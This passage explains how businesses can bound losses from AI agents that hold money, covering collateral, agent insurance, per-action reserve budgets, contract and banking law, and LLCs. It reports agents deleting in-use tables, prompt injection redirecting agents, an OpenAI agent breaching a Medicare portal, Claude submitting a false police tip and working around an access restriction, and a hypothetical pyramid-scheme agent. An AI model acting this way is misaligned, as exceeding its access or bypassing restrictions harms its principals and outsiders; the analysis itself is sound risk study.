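Collateral and insurance move a loss to someone else after it happens, while spending limits, escrow and proof checks are meant to stop a bad payment before the money is gone. Collateral is money or property that a service provider locks up and forfeits if its work fails. An insurer promises to pay for certain losses in return for a fee, called a premium.

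Insurance can in principle pay for losses that no payment limit would prevent. If the café's agent deleted the loyalty-card records, an insurer could pay the $2,000 it costs to rebuild them. Money can't repair every loss, though. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson gives the example of an agent that publishes a client's psychiatric records, which no payment can make private again.

Where money can repair the harm, the principal ends up with

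**net loss = loss + premium − compensation received.**

Compensation can't exceed the loss, the policy's limit or the money available to pay claims. It is zero if the policy doesn't cover the event or the claim fails. A bound on the net loss must therefore also assume that somebody has funded the compensation, that the policy covers whatever event causes the loss, and that the claim succeeds.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

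Hua and colleagues published the Agentic Risk Standard in April 2026 as open-source rules for paying agents and settling claims. The standard uses escrow alone for fee-only tasks, such as making slides, which risk only the price of the work. It adds an insurer, which it calls an underwriter, for fund-involving tasks, such as trading, where the agent needs the customer's money up front.

Suppose the café wants a used display fridge and hires a buying service for $30. The service's agent needs $600 up front to bid at auctions. Under the standard, the job would go like this:

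1. The café and the service sign an agreement that sets the task, the fee, the deadlines and what counts as failure.
2. The café puts the $30 fee into escrow.
3. The insurer reviews the job and either declines it or quotes a premium and the collateral it requires.
4. The café's owner pays the premium, and the service locks up the collateral.
5. The café's agent approves the release of the $600, and so does either the owner or the insurer. The service's agent then receives the money.
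6. The service's agent does the job and submits evidence, such as a receipt.
7. An evaluator compares the evidence with the agreement. If the job succeeded, the service gets its fee and its collateral back. If it failed in a way the policy covers, the café gets the fee back and can file a claim, which the insurer pays up to the policy's limit. The forfeited collateral goes towards that payment.

In the paper's example, a customer has an agent exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium is $0.20 and the collateral is $1, so the insurer carries most of the risk.

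If the insurer declines, or either side rejects its terms, the job can still go ahead uninsured, but only if the owner agrees to bear the whole risk, as an impatient owner might.

The insurance covers only failures under the signed agreement. If hidden text tricks the café's own agent into ordering the wrong fridge, and the service buys the fridge as ordered, the café cannot claim for the loss.

### What the café can still lose

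Suppose the service posts $400 and the insurer covers the other $200. The insurer puts the chance of failure at 5%, so it expects to pay $10. It adds a 20% loading for costs and profit and charges $12.

| After the service's agent loses the $600 | Café receives | Café's net loss |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral and insurer both pay | $600 | $12 |
| Only the collateral pays | $400 | $212 |
| The evaluator wrongly decides the job succeeded | Nothing | $642 |

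In the last row, the café also loses the $30 fee. An owner who trusts the evaluator and the locked collateral, but not the insurer, can treat $212 as the worst case. The main benefit of collateral is that a $600 job then uses only about a third of the café's monthly stake. If the owner trusts none of the three, the worst case is the full $642, which is more than the stake.

The collateral also has to keep its value. If the service posted a token it had issued itself, the token's price might collapse when customers learned that the service's agents were losing money.

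### The standard in simulation

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs that involved handling customers' money, with a median value of about $55 and an average failure rate of 15%. The insurer demanded more collateral for riskier jobs. Customers estimated the risk from a provider's last 100 jobs, with some error, and bought cover if their expected loss exceeded the premium. Providers were less willing to post collateral as the amount rose, with 90% agreeing when it was negligible and 10% when it equalled the customer's money. When a provider refused, half of the customers went ahead without cover.

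With no loading and perfect estimates of risk, customers chose cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their average loss fell by 61%. But the insurer finished $1,412 in debt. A 10% loading left it with $3,419. With a 100% loading, customers chose cover for only 12.6% of jobs, and their average loss fell by 24%. The collateral requirement also stopped some risky jobs from going ahead, which reduced failures by between 12% and 23%.

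The insurer's mistakes in estimating risk mattered more than its loading. When it failed to recognise any of the risk, low premiums led customers to buy cover for 82% of jobs, and it finished $67,483 in debt. Customers' losses fell the most, by up to 91%, when the insurer underestimated risk in this way. These reductions are overstated because the model treats every covered customer as fully compensated, even when the insurer has no money left, and leaves premiums out of customers' losses.

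The parameters are invented, so the results show how the parts interact but can't be used to estimate the price of real cover. The simulation also draws each failure independently, so it leaves out many failures with a shared cause, the event most likely to ruin an insurer.

### A hundred agents with the same fault

Suppose 100 cafés hire the same buying service on the same terms. The insurer expects five claims, or $1,000, and sets aside $4,000, enough for 20 claims. If failures are independent, the chance of more than 20 is about 1 in 50 million.

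If an update to the underlying model makes all 100 agents send the money to a fraudulent auction site, the cafés lose $60,000, and the insurer owes $20,000 but has only $4,000.

| Arrangement | Average paid to each café | Average net loss |
|---|---|---|
| $400 of collateral for each job, insurer pays in full | $600 | $12 |
| $400 of collateral for each job, insurer has $4,000 | $440 | $172 |
| One $8,000 pool of collateral for all jobs, insurer has $4,000 | $120 | $492 |
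| $400 of collateral for each job, policy excludes model faults | $400 | $212 |

Only collateral locked for a single job is unaffected by what happens to other jobs. A shared pool can run short of money even if every claim is valid. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes such a pool, from which a provider pays customers when its agent breaks a stated promise. The provider must initially deposit enough for at least one payout, however many customers it has. Claims are paid in the order customers file them, and if the pool runs out, the remaining claims wait until more money is added.

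Shared faults are a realistic worry because over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at those providers, because insurers can't yet carry that risk. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an agent insurance business, and several co-authors work for insurers, so this is advice from the industry's side. The exclusion would help insurers stay solvent, but it would remove the café's cover in the case where 100 agents fail together.

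### Charging a reserve before each action

An insurer can also control its exposure by limiting what an agent may do. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, describes software that charges each risky action against a budget before the action runs. The agent has no passwords of its own and can only propose actions. The software handles each proposal in three steps:

- **Quote.** It classifies the action and estimates a reserve, meaning a cautious figure for the extra loss the action could cause compared with a safe default.
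- **Bind.** If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the software deducts it and issues a permit for that action alone. Otherwise it chooses the safe default or asks a person.
- **Commit.** It runs the action only if the action and the relevant data still match the quote. If they don't, it makes a new quote or uses the safe default.

The safe default for a large refund is a draft that a person must approve. For a deletion, it is a log entry recording what the agent would have deleted. Reading data, adding records and making small payments carry no charge, because the software treats each of these actions as its own safe default. A wasted small payment therefore doesn't count as an extra loss, so the owner still needs a spending limit.

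#### The strict limit and the estimate

The total of all reserves charged never exceeds the budget. This is a strict limit, enforced by a ledger like the one for overlapping payments. The link between reserves and actual losses is statistical:

Pr(extra losses never exceed the reserves charged) ≥ 1 − *α*.

To get this result, the software allows each action a small chance of costing more than its reserve and keeps the sum of those chances at or below *α*. If *α* is 5% and is split equally across 100 actions, each reserve can have at most a 0.05% chance of being too small. This works even if the failures are related.

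This is still weaker than a bound on the worst case, because losses may exceed the reserves in up to 5% of cases, and nothing limits by how much. The estimates may also stop being valid when attackers change their methods. If 100 cafés used the same software, losses could exceed the reserves at all of them on the same day.

#### Chen's experiments

One experiment simulated five customer-service requests, including a suspicious refund and an account deletion, and wrongly refusing a customer counted as a loss too. "Authority allowed" is the share of the agent's actions that went ahead, with riskier actions given more weight.

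| Control | Authority allowed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Reserve budget of 200 | 40% | $42 |
| Reserve budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Reserve budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Reserve budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

A budget of 700 allowed slightly more than the fixed cap did, with about half the loss. A budget of 1,000 was too large to block anything.

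Chen also replayed recorded conversations from an airline benchmark. Raising the budget from 500 to 750 made bookings affordable, and the estimated loss rose from 24.9 to 356. A small budget increase can therefore add a lot of risk if it allows a new type of action.

In a live test, three AI models worked on a real database over 150 runs. Without controls, their mistakes cost $1,350 on one task and $700 on the other. A budget of 500 prevented the whole loss in all 30 runs that used it with the ordinary safe defaults. With a budget of 6,500, two models each deleted an in-use table in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. The software allowed the deletion because the budget could cover its reserve of about 6,360, which was nearly five times the actual loss.

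An early version blocked a $500 refund, which needed a reserve of 675 from a budget of 500, but allowed ten $50 coupons without reserving anything. The corrected version adds up payments to the same customer and checks the total before paying any of them. Like a spending limit, the system offers no protection if an attacker bypasses it.

The system controls which actions may run, but it doesn't pay claims. The café could receive compensation only if somebody held the reserve as real money.

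### Proving the claim

A café that can't prove its loss can't collect, even on a funded policy. In verifiable agent insurance, the provider's software records each tool call and sends the customer a signed fingerprint of the record, so that later changes can be detected. A customer who files a claim posts a bond, which goes to the provider if the claim fails. The customer wins if the provider doesn't give the records to an independent verifier within three days of the claim.

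In tests on three benchmarks, the system found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The detection rate rose to 79.8% when agents recorded permissions and sensitive actions in a structured form. The system also reported violations in about 7% of runs that had none. The method covers only rules that a program can check, such as "pay only these suppliers", and the payout is fixed regardless of how much the customer lost. It also relies on the provider to install the recording software correctly.

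Ordinary insurance leaves more room for argument about what caused a loss. If the café's agent deletes the loyalty-card records after reading hidden text in an email, the insurer could call it a hack, a software fault or a careless instruction, and a policy might cover only one of these. Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that insurers are still working out whether an autonomous agent fits their definition of an attacker. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a technical investigation before settling a major claim. An investigation could establish the cause, but it would cost far more than a $600 claim is worth.

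### Carelessness, fraud and the cost of collateral

People with insurance have less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. The café's owner might approve a doubtful auction because the insurer will pay, and the buying service might test its agent less. Collateral counters this by making the service pay first. But $400 of collateral isn't enough to deter theft. A dishonest service could keep the $600, forfeit the $400 and be $200 ahead, whereas doing the job would earn it $30. The café could also collude with the service and split the $200, at the insurer's expense.

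Customers can cheat under verifiable agent insurance too, by using prompt injection to make an agent break a promise and then claiming the payout. The designers accept this because they think an agent should keep its promises even under attack. A provider whose agent is easy to trick would soon run out of reserves.

Insurers usually respond to moral hazard by making the customer bear part of each loss and raising premiums after claims. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC links its prices to audits in which testers try to make an agent fail or leak data. Pearson points out that these methods stop working if an agent can escape its record of past losses by abandoning its identity.

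Requiring $600 of collateral would remove the profit from theft, but it would be hard on small providers. Even at $400 a job, a service with 100 jobs under way has $40,000 locked up. If a large company can borrow at 6% a year and a small one at 24%, a month's collateral costs the large company $2 per job and the small one $8, a big difference on a $30 fee. Customers might be left with a few large companies, whose agents could all share the same fault.

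Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes using audits to cap the total penalties an agent could owe at any time. The cap would depend on the agent's weakest score in a set of robustness tests. This could help a small provider with a good agent. But the cap applies to the penalties in the agent's contracts, not to what its customers might lose, and it covers only tasks that a program can check.

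### Policies on sale in 2026

Businesses can already buy insurance for agents' mistakes. Armilla sells a liability policy that lists claims arising from agents' actions, including wrong decisions and failures to escalate a problem to a person. It pays up to $25 million in total per insured business and up to $5 million per model. Underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, carry the risk. If 10,000 customers of one provider each lost $600 through the same model, their claims would total $6 million, more than the per-model limit.

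In February 2026, ElevenLabs announced an insurance policy, based on AIUC's standard, for its AI voice agents. Rooprai and Saini also list Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL, which cover risks such as underperforming models and false outputs.

Insurers are excluding AI losses from ordinary business policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for the US industry, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that such exclusions are spreading and that most customers haven't checked their cover. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that some insurers set a lower limit for AI losses within a policy, or make cover conditional on the customer disclosing how it uses and supervises AI. A café that has been insured for years may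 therefore have no cover for losses caused by its new agent.

A liability policy normally pays what the insured business owes to others, so the café's own policy wouldn't refund money its agent had wasted. A policy held by the buying service could help if the service was legally responsible for the café's loss, but providers' contracts often limit that responsibility. According to the paper on verifiable agent insurance, OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap their liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. For a café paying $20 a month, the cap would be $240.

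## Debts and legal liability beyond the stake

An agent can create a debt without paying anything. Suppose the café's agent has $600 in its account and emails a coffee supplier to accept a 12-month contract at $500 a month. The café has promised $6,000, ten times its stake, before any money has moved. The spending limit won't stop the monthly payments either, because each one is within it.

If the owner notices after the first payment and empties the agent's account, the payments stop but the contract still binds the café. The supplier can sue the café and collect from its main account. A court would normally award the supplier its lost profit rather than the remaining $5,500, because the supplier never delivered that coffee. If each month's coffee costs the supplier $350, its lost profit is $150 a month for 11 months, or $1,650. Including the first $500 payment, the café could lose $2,150,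 more than three times its stake.

Other promises have no maximum. Software terms often require the customer to compensate the seller for any claim arising from the customer's use. An agent can accept such terms with one click, and the owner can't reserve money for them because nobody knows how large a claim might be.

### Whose promise it is

An AI agent can't owe money, so the law has to decide whether its promise counts as the café's. In the United States, the main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws published in 1999. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it.

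The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) treats an "electronic agent" as a tool, and according to its official comments, whoever uses the tool is generally responsible for the results. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, that state's version of the rule, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. According to UETA's comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The comments also note that software may come to learn and act autonomously, in which case courts are free to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" to it.

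The federal E-SIGN Act (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, U.S. Code) likewise prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". As the software vendor TinyFish points out, the act doesn't define what makes an action attributable.

In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations' commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action, even if the outcome was unexpected. According to the official guide, attribution only identifies the person behind the action. Other law determines what that person owes, and they may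 still have a claim against the company that supplied the system.

A business can also be liable for what its software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument that Air Canada wasn't responsible for the chatbot's statements and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation rather than breach of contract, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind courts.

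Later that year, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against the provider of software that screened job applicants. The plaintiff argued that the provider had acted as the employers' agent and could itself be liable. The court did not decide whether the claim was true. The ruling suggests that a provider may share responsibility, but this would not necessarily release the business that used the software.

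Some liability arises from dealings with other buyers. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that agrees with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. Its principal could face an antitrust investigation over this agreement, even though it involved no payment.

### When a private limit binds the seller

The law has long dealt with human agents who exceed their instructions. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has permitted. It may also have apparent authority, which exists when the principal's conduct makes it reasonable for others to believe that the agent is acting for the principal (FindLaw, *Legal Issues in Contracting on the Internet*).

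Suppose the café's owner privately tells a human manager to commit to no more than $600, but lets the manager handle all the coffee orders. A supplier can reasonably assume that the manager may sign an ordinary supply contract. If the manager exceeds the limit, the owner can hold the manager responsible but can't use the limit as a defence against the supplier. The risk therefore falls on the owner, who chose the manager and could have told the supplier about the limit.

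These rules don't fit software perfectly, because UETA treats an AI agent as a tool rather than a person with authority. But a court could easily reach the same result, since the owner gave the agent the café's name and email account and the supplier had no reason to suspect a limit.

| Situation | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The supplier didn't know of the limit, and the order was ordinary for a café | The contract binds the café |
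| The supplier didn't know of the limit, but the price was absurd | The café may be able to cancel, if the supplier should have noticed the mistake |
| The supplier knew of the limit before agreeing | The café has a strong defence |
| The owner learned of the contract and kept accepting deliveries | The contract probably binds the café, even if the supplier knew of the limit |

The second row depends on the law of mistake, and UETA gives more protection when a person makes the error than when software does. Suppose the owner types 1,000 instead of 100 on a supplier's automated website, and the site offers no chance to correct the error. The owner can undo the order if they report the error promptly, return the goods as instructed and don't benefit from them. If the café's agent makes the same error, the café doesn't have this right and must rely on any security procedure the two sides agreed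 on, on its contract or on the general law of mistake, which usually requires more than showing that one side made a mistake.

*Quoine v. B2C2* (2020) shows how hard it can be to undo a mistaken trade made by software. A fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, caused programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and Singapore's highest court held that this broke its contract with B2C2, the trader that had profited. The majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, and did not find that he knew others would trade at such prices only by mistake. Those programs followed fixed rules, but if a language model accepts an absurd price, it is much less clear whose knowledge a court should examine.

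UNCITRAL's Model Law has an optional article on unexpected actions. The supplier could not rely on the agent's acceptance if two conditions held:

- the café could not reasonably have expected the agent to accept;
- the supplier knew, or should have known, that the café did not expect it.

According to UNCITRAL's guide, the article covers programming errors and interference by third parties, so it could apply to prompt injection. The café may still have trouble meeting the first condition, because prompt injection is a well-known risk and a supplier could argue that anyone who gives an agent an email account should expect it to accept a bad deal occasionally. The article also applies "unless otherwise agreed", so a supplier could exclude it in its standard terms.

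### Telling the seller about the limit

Publishing the limit makes the second condition much easier to prove. If the café's agent had to present a signed mandate before making any agreement, a supplier that read "no commitments above $600" could hardly claim to have relied on a $6,000 acceptance. The mandate would also weaken a claim of apparent authority, because the owner would have told the supplier the agent's limit.

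A mandate that limits payments to "$600 a month" could strengthen the supplier's case, since a contract at $500 a month appears to comply. The mandate should limit the total value and length of any commitment and exclude open-ended promises to compensate the seller. The supplier also has to receive these terms before agreeing, because a mandate that only the payment company sees is still a private limit as far as the supplier is concerned.

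A signed agreement with each supplier would be stronger. The café and its roaster could agree in advance that an order from the agent that would take the café's total unpaid commitments to the roaster above $200 is binding only if the owner signs it with a separate key. UNCITRAL's Model Law supports this by giving priority to any attribution procedure the parties have agreed on. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for businesses that use automated systems, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 draft.

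If three suppliers each agreed to a $200 ceiling, the agent's outstanding commitments to them would be limited to $600. None of the payment limits could bound new obligations this way. But an agent that can email anyone or accept terms on any website can still make promises to a seller that hasn't signed such an agreement. For the $600 limit to cover all commitments, software outside the agent would have to restrict where it can send messages, and a court would have to enforce the agreements as written.

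### Legal caps on unauthorised payments

The law already limits what customers can lose when somebody uses their card or account without permission. In the US, the limits are set by Regulation Z for credit cards and Regulation E for electronic transfers from consumer accounts. The main European counterparts are the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017.

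| Payment | Most the customer can lose to unauthorised use |
|---|---|
| US credit card | $50 |
| US debit card or other electronic transfer, if the customer reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning of it | $50 |
| The same, if the customer reports it later | $500 |
| US transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer, if the customer still hasn't reported it | No cap |
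| EU, lost, stolen or misappropriated card or other means of payment | €50 |
| UK, the same | £35 |

The European caps don't protect customers who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

The café gets less protection than a household. Regulation E covers only accounts used mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it excludes the café's business account. The $50 credit card cap does apply to business cards, but a company with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms.

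These caps cover only unauthorised payments, not everything an agent does. The cap clearly applies if a thief steals the café's credit card number, but if the owner gave the number to an agent that then overspent, whether it applies depends again on authority. US law counts a credit card payment as unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it.

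Under Regulation E's official commentary, a consumer who gives a family member or co-worker access to an account is fully liable for the resulting transfers, even if that person exceeds the consumer's instructions. This liability lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. But a transfer is unauthorised if the person making it got access through fraud or robbery.

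If an attacker hijacks an agent, the bank can compare the agent to a family member who overspent, while the customer can compare the attacker to a thief. Beliūnas (2026) argues in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that under Regulation E, sharing a password with an agent can shift the loss to the customer.

### What banks say in late 2026

Several large US banks have tried to use their terms to treat an AI agent's transactions as the customer's own. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced that from 24 November the bank may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as coming directly from the customer, and may block such tools. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, reports that the terms also cover business banking and quotes a provision that an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized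 directly by you". Inteligencia (2026), in *AI Agent Liability*, lists Citi, PNC and Citizens as taking a similar position.

The banks have a reasonable argument, since they can't see what the customer told the agent, and many of these agents log in without the bank's approval. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and others were rushing to contain the risk. But the banks also have a commercial interest in the outcome, because several are building their own AI assistants (Colliander, 2026, in *Bankerna*).

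Such terms may have less force against consumers, because US law does not let a bank use a contract to take away a consumer's rights over electronic transfers. If a court decided that a hijacked agent's transfer was unauthorised, the caps would apply whatever the bank's terms said. The café has no such protection for its business account, so the same terms could leave it with the whole loss.

In June, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026) reported that the state's acting superintendent of financial services wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI use grows. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents were unfair. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*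 expect the question to reach the courts.

### Purchases that were authorised but unwanted

Many bad purchases don't count as "unauthorised", even when the term is read broadly. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer in which the airline's agent removes the checked bags. Every payment is within the budget, and every seller delivers what the agent ordered.

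How the family paid may affect its chances of a refund. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute. US credit card customers can challenge a charge for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, while the federal rules for debit cards mainly cover unauthorised transfers and processing errors. Neither protection helps much if the hotel is as the seller described it.

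Better records don't settle the dispute either. Fortune points out that the shop, the payment service and the agent's provider may all have accurate records of the shirt that an agent bought without permission. The article's headline says that Google's AP2 tracks spending but is "no help" with an unapproved purchase. Wagman argues that a signature can prove what a user authorised but not that the agent interpreted it correctly.

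This criticism is fair, but AP2's records could still affect who wins a dispute. The buyer has a much better case against the seller if a mandate shows that the seller received a limit and ignored it. The records help the buyer far less when the agent stayed within its limits but chose badly, as it did with the holiday.

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the US standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require evidence linking the user's instructions to the shop's and payment service's records.

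Contract law usually decides whether the buyer or the seller bears a loss, and it is usually the buyer. Wagman therefore overstates the gap in the law by saying that no rule decides how to allocate losses among the buyer, the agent's provider, the seller, the shopping platform and the payment company. It is harder to say whether the buyer can then recover the money from the agent's provider, whose terms may limit its liability to a year of fees.

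A New York enforcement attorney on the panel that PYMNTS covered said that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. Wagman, who founded an AI company, suggests asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. He cites the card industry's switch to chips, when any party that had not adopted them became liable for certain counterfeit fraud. A similar rule for agents might make a seller pay if it ignored a signed limit, and a provider pay if it never turned the user's instruction into a signed limit. Wagman doubts that the industry will write such rules by itself, because each company would rather somebody else took the loss.

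For now, some companies avoid the question by keeping a person involved. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, and its agents can pay sellers only after the user approves each purchase. According to Wagman, OpenAI's terms leave sellers responsible for delivery and returns and preserve existing card protections.

### A company that holds only the stake

The café's owner could also limit the loss by forming a limited-liability company, or LLC, which is a separate legal person that can own property and owe debts. An LLC's owners normally risk only what they put into it. The café's owner could give the LLC $600 and have the agent make every agreement in its name. If the agent then signed the $6,000 coffee contract for the LLC, the supplier could take the LLC's $600 but not the café's $20,000.

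An LLC's limited liability is the only legal mechanism here that works against sellers who have signed nothing in advance. It also covers promises with no maximum on the amount owed, and many claims by people who never dealt with the agent. It doesn't protect anything the LLC owns, so the owner would have to keep customer records and other valuable property elsewhere.

The protection depends on how the owner and the agent behave:

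- The agent must make clear that it is acting for the LLC. If it orders from the café's email address, the supplier can reasonably believe that it is dealing with the café.
- The owner must not guarantee the LLC's debts. Careful suppliers often ask a new company for a personal guarantee or payment in advance.
- The owner remains liable for their own wrongdoing. Somebody whom the agent harms could argue that the owner was negligent in setting it up or ignored warnings about it.

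An LLC also costs money to run. In California, it normally owes at least $800 a year in tax, which is more than the café's monthly stake.

#### When courts look past the company

Courts sometimes hold owners responsible for a company's debts, which is called piercing the corporate veil. The tests vary between US states, but courts commonly look for owners who mix the company's money with their own, ignore its separate existence or use it to commit fraud. Many also consider whether the company ever had enough money for the risks of its business, which is a danger for an LLC that deliberately holds only $600.

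*Minton v. Cavaney* (1961) arose after a girl drowned in a swimming pool run by a company with no substantial assets. California's highest court said the lack of assets could make those who controlled the company personally liable, but sent the case back so the defendant could contest the original claim. New York's highest court was more cautious in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), where a taxi had injured a pedestrian. The owner had split his taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that this arrangement alone did not make him personally liable.

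An owner therefore can't treat the $600 as a certain limit on losses, as they could the balance of a prefunded wallet. Keeping separate accounts and buying suitable insurance would make that limit more likely to hold, but a judge would decide whether it did only after the harm had happened.

#### People who never agreed to the limit

An LLC limits the owner's loss by leaving the rest with somebody else. A coffee supplier can check the company's finances, charge more or refuse credit, but people the agent harms outside any contract can't protect themselves this way. Suppose the agent publishes a false claim that a nearby bakery has mice, and the bakery loses $40,000 in sales. If the LLC has only $600 and no insurance, the bakery bears $39,400 of the loss unless it can recover from the owner or the agent's provider.

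Limited liability also gives the owner less reason to prevent such harm, since a careful agent costs more and the owner would not pay for most of the damage. In 1991, the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued that shareholders should have to pay their proportional share of a company's debts to people it injures. An easier change would be to require insurance for agents that can harm outsiders, as most places do for cars. The taxi companies in *Walkovszky* had the insurance the law required, but it covered only $10,000 per cab, and the pedestrian was claiming $500,000.

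## Open-ended tasks and the losses no payment limit covers

An order for coffee beans is a narrow task. The owner can list the acceptable suppliers, goods and prices beforehand, and software can check the agent's choices against that list. An instruction to "keep the café supplied and improve its margins" (the share of sales left after costs) is open-ended, because nobody can list in advance every action it might involve or every acceptable result. The agent might look for a cheaper milk supplier, drop a cake that sells badly or write to customers who have stopped coming.

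To do these things, it needs more than a payment account:

| Access | Why the agent needs it | What could go wrong without a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Email | To negotiate with suppliers | It insults the only local dairy, or accepts a contract |
| Supplier accounts | To change and cancel orders | It cancels the milk before a busy weekend |
| Customer data | To see what regulars buy | It discloses their names and addresses |
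| Website | To update the menu and prices | It lists a cake as nut-free when it isn't |

The $600 spending limit has no effect on anything in the right-hand column. Suppose the agent spends nothing all month but posts the customer list online. The café spends $1,500 informing everyone on the list and loses $200 a month in sales for a year. Using the four terms of loss, the total is 0 − 0 + 0 + 3,900 = $3,900, all of it in the last term, which the limit doesn't cover.

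### Damage without a payment

Deleted data is the easiest of these losses to bound. If the café copies its records every night to a place the agent can't reach, a deletion can destroy at most a day's entries, though the café must still restore the rest. A backup doesn't help with a leaked secret, because the café can't recall the copies that strangers have made. Damage to the café's reputation is hard even to measure, because much of the loss is customers who never come.

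Two incidents in 2026 show how such losses arise. In both, the agent's principal was the company that had built it.

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending, and it took both public and non-public data. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the incident happened during internal training and evaluation.

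The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information, or had deleted anything. But Services Australia's security staff had to investigate, partly overnight, and the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers and that the company conceded it had botched its handling of the incident.

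In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could fine any frontier AI company operating in Australia. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that his government had accepted an inquiry's recommendations, including possible changes to criminal law. It was still unclear whether OpenAI's breach had broken any existing law.

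Nobody could have estimated this loss in May. Some of it came from what people did after the agent had stopped. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia until 10 September, and Albanese complained to the company's chief executive about the delay. Even a perfect record of the agent's actions would not have been enough to predict the loss from the late notice.

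The second incident took place on 18 July. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later.

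The police then found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A filter that Anthropic did not control kept the harm small. If the tip had gone through, detectives might have spent days on it, and a victim's family might have heard about a new lead.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action and reports that they had minimal real-world impact. In one kind, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. A spending limit can't prevent an agent from getting something without paying for it. A tight budget might even make an agent that is trying hard to finish its task more likely to do this.

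The four-term formula also leaves out harm to outsiders unless somebody makes the principal pay for it, because it counts only the principal's losses. The false tip, for example, could have caused the police large losses without Anthropic losing anything. A bound on what the principal can lose therefore doesn't bound the harm its agent can do.

The gap is widest when the harmful action is profitable. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, imagine an agent that is told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings and does so by launching a pyramid scheme. A spending limit would not stop the scheme, because money would flow into the principal's account. Under the formula, the principal would have a net gain until the victims sued.

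### Results that nobody can specify

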